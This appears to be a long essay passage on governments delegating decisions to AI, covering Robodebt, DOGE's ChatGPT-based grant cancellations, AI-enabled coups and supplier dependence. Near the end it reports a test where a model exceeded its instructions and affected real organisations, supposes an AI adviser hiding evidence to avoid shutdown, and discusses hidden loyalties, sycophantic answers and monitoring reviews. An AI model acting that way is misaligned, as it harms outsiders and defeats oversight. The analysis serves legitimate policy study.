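Suppose a flood warning costs £2 million in closed roads and emergency staff, and prevents £40 million of damage if a flood comes. The warning is worth issuing when the chance of a flood is above 5% (2 ÷ 40). When the chance is just above 5%, about 19 warnings in 20 will be false alarms. If false alarms led half the residents to ignore warnings, each warning would prevent only £20 million of damage, and the threshold would rise to 10%. Elected officials should decide in advance how to value lives and disruption, and an AI system can then issue warnings by itself, because minutes may matter. It should not be able to cancel a human forecaster's warning,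 because a missed flood can kill people, which is worse than losing a day to a false alarm. Humans should still decide whether to force people to leave their homes, because doing so restricts their liberty.

A tax rate is harder to delegate because people disagree about what taxes are for. Whoever chose the goal for a system like the AI Economist would be settling that disagreement for everyone else. Estlund argues that a citizen can be obliged to pay an unjustly high tax if a working democracy passed it after hearing and answering her objections. She would have had no such hearing if an AI system had set the rate directly. Parliament could still delegate a narrow task. It might set a revenue target for fuel duty and let a system change the rate by up to a penny a litre each quarter, under a law that expires after two years.

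A declaration of war does badly on all four questions. Nobody can bring back the dead or observe what would have happened without the war, and citizens often disagree about what would justify it. An attack may leave only minutes to respond, but a government can authorise specific defences in advance, such as shooting down incoming missiles, without letting an AI system start a war. Leaders can start wars out of fear or overconfidence, which is a good reason to make them consult an AI adviser first, and McEvoy's argument requires only that.

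## Keeping someone answerable when a system decides

When a government relies on a system and the result harms people, somebody should have to explain what happened, correct it and compensate them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap", because their makers could not predict their actions and their operators could not control them. In the best-documented failures so far, people could have predicted and prevented the harm, but the institutions involved made it hard to find out who had decided what.

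### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services that became a budget measure in 2015. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and worked roughly like this:

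1. A computer compared the income that people had reported to the department with the annual income in their tax records.
2. If the figures didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
3. If the person didn't reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the computer divided the annual income by the 26 fortnights in a year.
4. It recalculated the person's benefits as if they had earned that average in every fortnight, and the department demanded the difference.

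The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from an annual total. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and properly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

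Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the student would appear to owe A$5,850 (13 × A$450), although she owes nothing.

Income averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' academic year doesn't match the tax year. Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

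Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, refers to more than 500,000 victims, which seems to be a broader count. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

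Officials had many chances to stop the scheme. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow this kind of averaging, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the problem. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, but the department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised.

People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. That tier did not publish its decisions. The government could have appealed to the second tier, which published its decisions, but it did not, and it kept sending debt notices to everyone else. It conceded only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court.

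Compensation has taken much longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that victims received about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds, and that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the new money, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of A$3,800 each. The full settlement is A$548.5 million, and people had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim (the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025)). Someone the government wrongly charged in 2016 has therefore waited about ten years.

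Robodebt automated a simple division and used no machine learning, so it is not evidence about the accuracy of modern AI. A language model that read each person's payslips might well have produced fewer false debts.

Robodebt is better evidence about how governments use systems of any kind than about AI in particular. Automation spread one legal mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme also made people disprove their debts, so anyone who had lost their payslips looked like a debtor. Lawyers could state the rule in a sentence and explain why it was unlawful, and officials still carried on, so opacity was not the main problem. If the system had used a modern AI model, the lawyers might have taken much longer to work out the rule.

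### Cancelling grants with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The grantees sued. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

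President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and certain other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated existing grants by how closely they related to these subjects. Two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had created to cut spending, then took over the review. Neither had previously worked in government or assessed a humanities project.

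One of them, Justin Fox, went through grants that NEH staff had not linked to the forbidden subjects. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be shorter than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

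ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also answered yes for a whaling museum, because the planned exhibition was meant to be "inclusive". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT was giving the answers its user seemed to want. The words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain many of the mistakes, since most work in the humanities relates in some way to a group of people.

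A more accurate model would probably have saved few of the grants. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants (roughly 97%) for cancellation and spared about 40. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, asked Fox to keep any grant whose written rationale showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. ChatGPT seems mainly to have supplied written reasons for cuts the two men wanted to make anyway.

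By law, the chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) decides on grants after hearing from an expert council. The cancellation letters carried the name of McDonald, the acting chairman, but DOGE staff wrote them, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. He did not know that they had used ChatGPT. McDonald told Fox, a DOGE staffer, in an email that "it's your decision", yet the government told the court that McDonald had made the final decision. Judge McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

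The government also suggested that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". On that reasoning, there is no responsibility gap in this case, because an official who relies on a model's reasons is as answerable for them as for his own.

The court found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government appealed in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, so a higher court could still overturn the ruling.

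Most of these facts came out only because the judge insisted. The government first gave her 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT or explained who had chosen the grants. After she ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more.

### Contracts for veterans' hospitals

DOGE used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where no court has reconstructed the decisions. In June 2025 ProPublica obtained the code of a tool that the software engineer Sahil Lavingia had written by his second day on the job. The tool used language models to label contracts the department could do without as "munchable". It gave the models only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and its instructions did not explain how the VA works or which services the law requires.

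The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued over a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also flagged part of the department's purchasing system. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

It is less clear whether anyone did. Lavingia said he only handed over a list, VA staff corrected errors, and people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The department described several rounds of review by its own experts. But many employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff were told in an internal email to defend a threatened contract in 255 characters or fewer.

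ProPublica found that the department later cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, because officials were also choosing contracts in other ways. ProPublica later reported that Senate Democrats had counted 655 cancelled contracts in a review, dozens more than the department had disclosed. If Congress can't get an accurate list of cancelled contracts, it can't work out which cancellations began with the tool.

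### Repealing and drafting regulations

DOGE's largest plan was to use AI to help remove half of all federal regulations. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, describes a tool that would analyse about 200,000 rules and select around 100,000 for deletion. In under two weeks, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). An employee there said it had made several errors.

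FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a tool called SweetREX that was meant to recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule at HUD. Lawyers would review its suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made deletion "the default case", so no one had to do anything unless they disagreed, in which case they had to write down why.

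That default matters a great deal when reviewers are short of time. Suppose the tool recommends 500 deletions, 100 of them mistaken, and staff can properly check only 150. If they pick the 150 at random and spot every mistake, they will catch about 30. With deletion as the default, the other 70 or so mistaken deletions go through. If each rule stayed in force until someone checked it, no mistaken deletions would go through, but about 280 sensible ones would have to wait.

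DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the review of 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the estimate's assumptions were "wildly incorrect" because such reviews often took weeks. If the 36 hours meant staff time, reviewers would have spent 1.3 seconds on each comment.

There is little evidence that these tools have changed the law. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had repealed or written any rule based on SweetREX's output. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the large number of repeals expected had not yet happened.

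The Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write new rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's top lawyer told colleagues a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". At a demonstration in December, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the actual text of the rule seemed to be missing. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

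The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) now requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in any final document. That employee needs enough time for the review. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can properly review. At 20 minutes a draft, one person could generate 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer needed two days to check each one, checking that day's drafts would take 48 days of legal work. The Department of Transportation has lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office.

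Ascher also argues that agencies should not use a model when checking its answer would take as much work as finding it themselves. A lawyer can check a rule against one court judgment, but would struggle to check it against every relevant one. He adds that reviewers should see the prompts so they can spot leading questions. An NEH reviewer who saw "relate at all" in the prompt would have had good reason to distrust the answers.

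### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take over the awarding of government contracts. He said this would rid tenders of corruption. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. A decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a person was legally answerable for it.

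By August 2026 the government had not fully set out Diella's role, so Diella is not yet an example of AI awarding contracts, although people often describe it as one. To show that Diella had reduced corruption, the government would have to publish which tenders Diella assessed, what it recommended, who approved the results and how often losing bidders successfully complained.

Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, has sued over their use, saying she agreed to represent the online assistant and not a government minister. Anti-corruption prosecutors are also investigating suspected manipulation of tenders at the state agency that built Diella. Diella's own development was not among the affected tenders, so the investigation is not evidence that anyone corrupted the system.

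Officials can rig a tender before any bids arrive, for example by demanding experience that only one company has. A system that scored every bid perfectly would still choose that company. The people who write the requirements and maintain the system would need independent scrutiny even if Diella worked as promised.

### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. The government is also introducing AI-assisted lawmaking, in which a system links laws to court rulings and public services and suggests amendments. It expects this to speed up legislation by as much as 70%. It also plans to have AI agents run half of government operations within two years.

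These announcements give starting dates and targets rather than results. Outsiders cannot tell from a cabinet seat how often ministers asked for the system's advice or followed it. Faster lawmaking is an improvement only if the laws are at least as good, and courts and citizens may need years to find out whether they are. A ministry could reach the target of "half of government operations" by counting appointment reminders and address changes, or by letting agents refuse visas. To tell which, outsiders would need a list of the operations, along with the error rate for each and the number of decisions that people later reversed.

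When an AI holds an advisory seat, responsibility is fairly simple to assign because the ministers still decide. It is harder to assign when AI agents complete thousands of cases a day. If nobody approves each case, the government has to name someone to answer for the whole process, including the cases that person never saw.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

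As Green pointed out, an agency can avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by giving a person a token role. European regulators say in their guidance that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. In 2025 the same court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that providing a complicated formula isn't enough.

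Article 22 would probably have covered Robodebt if the scheme had operated in Europe, because it imposed debts on individuals. But the article protects people only against decisions about them in particular, so it would not cover a model that selected safety regulations for repeal, or one that advised a cabinet to close every school.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendments that delayed the Article 27 assessments also postponed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and policing and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

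The EU AI Act lists systems that decide on benefits or reclaim them as high-risk. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, though, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt therefore can't rely on AI law alone.

The third kind of protection is the duty to give reasons, which is older than computers. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. McMahon quotes the Supreme Court's demand for "genuine justifications for important decisions". An invented reason would defeat the purpose of this duty, whether a lawyer or a language model wrote it.

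According to another article on Notice & Comment, this duty conflicts with the use of tools such as SweetREX, which runs mainly on Gemini, because the government is unlikely to know fully how Google trained the model. But an official can still use such a tool and meet the duty. If a model flags a housing rule as a duplicate of a later one, she can compare the two and give the duplication as her reason, without explaining how the model detected it. The problem arises when she repeals the rule based only on the model's output and looks for a reason afterwards.

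### What would have exposed the failures

Laws like these help only if someone can find out what happened, so the practical arrangements for doing so matter just as much. The table applies four of these arrangements to the cases with documented decisions.

| | Robodebt | NEH grants | VA contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The 2014 legal advice, attached to the cabinet proposal | Every prompt and answer, with the name of the person who accepted it | The pages the tool read and the reason for each cancellation |
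| Named official | Someone who certifies that the debts are lawful | The chairman, after reading the real reasons | The person who approved each cancellation |
| Appeal | Tribunal defeats reported to the minister and published | Time for grantees to object before losing the money | Time for hospitals to make a proper case |
| Power to stop | Suspension of all similar debts after a defeat | A refusal by the chairman that DOGE could not overrule | A hold on any contract whose details are wrong |

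**Records** have to survive until somebody needs them. The Department of Transportation's AI policy deletes prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system, so they have to recognise what will matter. The first NEH lawsuit began on 1 May 2025, about four weeks after the cancellations. Under a seven-day limit, the prompts would have been deleted by then unless someone had saved them. ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox had put them in spreadsheets. For decisions that people can challenge, it would be safer to keep everything until the time for appeals has run out.

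A named official needs the authority to say no. The NEH had a named official, but DOGE used his name without letting him decide. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. One safeguard is to record how often the official rejects the system's output. If the official has rejected nothing in 1,000 cases, either the system is extraordinarily good or the official isn't really reviewing its output.

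Appeals should also protect people who don't appeal. When a tribunal finds that an automated decision broke the law, the agency should have to look for every other decision made the same way. It should also check a random sample of decisions, because many people lack the time or confidence to complain. The checkers must go back to the original evidence. Repeating Robodebt's income averaging would have confirmed every false debt, but an auditor who looked at payslips would have found the error within days.

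The power to stop a system also has to belong to someone who doesn't depend on its success. Robodebt was a budget measure, so ending it meant giving up expected savings. The officials who received the legal warnings worked for the departments that had promised those savings. An independent body could suspend a system after the government lost, say, three tribunal cases on the same legal point, and lift the suspension once a court had settled the law.

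A government can realistically stop using an automated system only if people can take over the work. A department that suspended a debt-collection system would lose some money for a while. If it had dismissed the staff who used to pay benefits and then suspended the system that replaced them, people would be unable to buy food or pay rent. Before a government hands over such a task, it should practise doing the work without the system for a week, and keep enough trained staff to do so.

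## Who gains power when governments depend on AI

A government that replaces staff with AI loses people who can take over when a system fails and who can refuse an unlawful order. Dependence on AI could give unaccountable power to a leader who no longer needs officials' cooperation. It could also give power to a supplier whose model shapes the government's decisions, or whose withdrawal would halt them. The AI system itself might also pursue aims that nobody chose. Safeguards against one of these dangers can make another worse.

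### A leader who no longer needs officials

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

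Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, from clerks to soldiers. If AI systems did most of that work, a handful of people might be enough. Three conditions would make this more likely:

- The AI systems in a government or army are loyal to its leader rather than to the law.
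- Someone has built a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone.
- A small group has sole access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. All 20 will comply only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If an AI model that never refuses replaces 18 of them, the order will be carried out 81% of the time (0.9²).

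A model that refused unlawful orders could be a good safeguard. Its 18 copies would probably all refuse or all comply, so if it refused nine times in ten, the order would go through about 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.81). Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to build systems that follow the law and won't help anyone seize power. They also want auditors to search for hidden loyalties. But whoever controls the model can retrain it, which may be much easier than persuading 18 people.

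One objection is that although AI can draft orders, occupying a parliament still takes soldiers or a great many robots. This need for physical force makes a sudden coup less likely for now, but it is less of an obstacle to a leader who already holds office and uses AI to monitor opponents and replace uncooperative officials faster than courts can respond.

Another objection is that an AI system able to seize a country for a leader could also keep it for itself. The leader would have to trust the AI and could no longer rely on people to control it. This might deter a cautious leader, but an overconfident one could destroy the constitution and also lose control to the system.

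Officials also obstruct lawful orders, and voters who elected a government to change a policy have reason to resent that. AI could make the state more responsive to those voters. The case for keeping officials who can refuse orders is therefore strongest when the orders involve force, elections, courts or surveillance, and much weaker when they involve routine payments.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

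Citizens could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that voting is only one reason states serve their people. States also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey most laws voluntarily, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

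AI could weaken each of these ties. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, all from taxes on people's work and spending. A policy that cuts people's incomes by 10% would cost the government about £10 billion a year. If people paid only £20 billion of the £100 billion and AI companies paid the rest, the same policy would cost about £2 billion, so the government would have much less financial reason to avoid it.

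Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that depend on AI with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The United Arab Emirates, a standard example of a rentier state, also plans to automate much of its government. Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary incentives to create this dependence on AI, as ministries automate to save money and armies automate because their rivals have. They expect elections to continue, but with ministers increasingly asking AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

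A government could protect living standards by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them. Making every AI system do what its user asked would not be enough either, because society as a whole could still drift away from what people want.

The evidence from oil states is disputed. Haber and Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that timing matters and that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. But Norway still needs human officials,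 police and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced them.

Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live in states that still depend on their working children. A more hopeful reply is that citizens will also have capable AI, and can use it to notice what is happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, though they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

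*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, shared by several such scenarios, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. A long stall would mean that people were still needed in many jobs, and would give governments time to adapt. There has been no sign of a stall so far, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes an apparent acceleration. Still, the argument depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all the work a state relies on, so it is better treated as a reason to watch for warning signs than as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and policymaking, and whether voting still changes outcomes.

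### A supplier that can shape or interrupt government

A supplier influences a government's decisions through the model's training and standing instructions. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This change was easy to notice. If an update made a model recommend privatisation 55% of the time instead of 50%, a ministry would need about 1,600 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the change. The ministry could run this test after every update, but a minister who asked the model a few questions would notice nothing unusual.

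The supplier may also try to influence the laws that govern it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had often supported safety measures that cost it money, but agreed it could have handled the matter better. He also wrote that strong resistance to corporate power is healthy in a free society.

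Lobbying is normal for large companies, but officials do not usually analyse a bill with an AI model made by the company that wrote the bill. In that situation, a ministry should use another supplier's model, or none, to analyse the bill.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work.

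The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed the kind of national-security risk the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

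The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The San Francisco court had ruled that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government's case is understandable, because an army can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker might restrict, and decisions about lawful force belong to elected leaders. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomes the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

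Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

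The majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic, since every company that trains and updates a model can influence it. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers. The company then couldn't suddenly change or withdraw the model, but the model would become outdated and keep whatever tendencies the company had trained into it.

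A supplier's refusal could stop an elected government from defending the country, but it could also stop a leader from spying on opponents, so both sides in this dispute can point to a real risk. A company is an odd choice to set limits on an army, because voters can't remove its executives and it can change those limits for commercial reasons. But its limits may be the only ones available if no law covers the issue. Congress could settle the question for every supplier by writing the permitted uses of autonomous weapons and surveillance into a statute, which a later Congress could change.

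#### Nineteen days without two models

A government can also cut off a supplier's customers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which US officials would see leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

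The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A government has good reasons to want this power, because a model that helps people attack computer networks or build weapons can do harm within days of its release. The objection is that officials who can withdraw a model without published criteria can also reward compliant companies and punish critics. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was still keeping the details secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are using the power to prevent harm or to reward and punish companies.

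Any office that relied on one of those models would have had to manage without it for 19 days. Governments sometimes make major decisions much faster than that, as when British ministers took one day to plan the closure of every school. A second supplier normally helps a lot. If two suppliers each fail on 2% of days, independently of each other, both fail on the same day only 0.04% of the time. But a British ministry that used two American suppliers could lose both at once through a single order from the US government.

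### A system with aims nobody chose

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI adviser might hide evidence that would lead officials to switch it off, or work around a restriction to finish a task. This differs from value capture, in which people themselves come to pursue a poor measure.

Models have already taken actions that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. This is evidence that a capable model may overstep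 its instructions while pursuing a goal, but not that the model wanted power.

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they could use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit many of the harms. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as the models grow.

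METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

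The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

A government can take some comfort from the conclusion, but if a system is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that comfort weakens with every more capable model. Newer models have come out since July. Giving a system control over payments, records or weapons also increases the harm it could do, even if its abilities stay the same.

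Giving reviewers better access does not always give the public better evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A ministry that reads these reviews can't see much of the evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement.

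Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop on this basis. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Governments could require suppliers to share more with official inspectors, but the inspectors would lack the same methods.

### Safeguards and their costs

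The table compares five safeguards against a leader, a supplier and a misaligned system.

| Safeguard | Against a leader | Against a supplier | Against a misaligned system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Weak, because the leader can pick the most compliant | Strong, unless one government controls them all | Helps if the models fail differently | Repeated testing and training |
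| Publicly owned model | Can make things worse | Strong | Lets inspectors look inside | Computers, scarce staff, weaker performance |
| Published instructions | Exposes open orders, but not hidden loyalties | Partial | Weak | Attackers can study them |
| Equal access for other institutions | Strong if they have real powers | Weak if all use one supplier | More people look for errors | Money and leaks of secrets |
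| Officials able to work without AI | Strong | Strong | Makes it practical to switch the system off | Salaries and regular practice |

Public ownership of an AI model can protect a government from its supplier, but it can also remove a check on that government. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in 2025, along with its training data and methods. Anyone can download it, so no company can withdraw it from a ministry that runs its own copy. But if a prime minister's office controlled the only model that the civil service used, no outside company could refuse the office's requests to change it. A public model is safer if an independent body controls it, as with official statistics, and if another model is available for comparison.

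Publishing an AI system's standing instructions takes little effort. xAI began publishing Grok's after the incident with the chatbot, so that outsiders could look for similar changes. A government could do the same for its AI advisers, keeping only some military instructions secret and letting a parliamentary committee read those. This would expose an order to favour the governing party but not a loyalty trained into the model, which is why Davidson and colleagues also want technical audits.

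Keeping staff who can do the work without AI is the only one of the five measures that helps strongly against both a leader and a supplier, and it also makes a misaligned system easier to switch off. But it is the hardest to defend in a budget. Suppose a department of 1,000 people automates nearly everything but keeps 150 to practise the work, at £60,000 each. That costs £9 million a year, and in most years the department will seem to get nothing for it. The 150 must also have the authority to refuse an order, or a leader can bypass them.

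Kulveit and colleagues warn that such safeguards give up some of AI's benefits, and that the more valuable those benefits are, the more people will try to get around the rules. A country that limits AI may also fall behind one that doesn't. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps and to depend on international agreement to succeed. A few safeguards have little effect on competitiveness, though. Publishing an AI system's instructions doesn't slow anyone down, and using a second supplier may even lower prices.

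### Stronger parliaments, courts and oppositions

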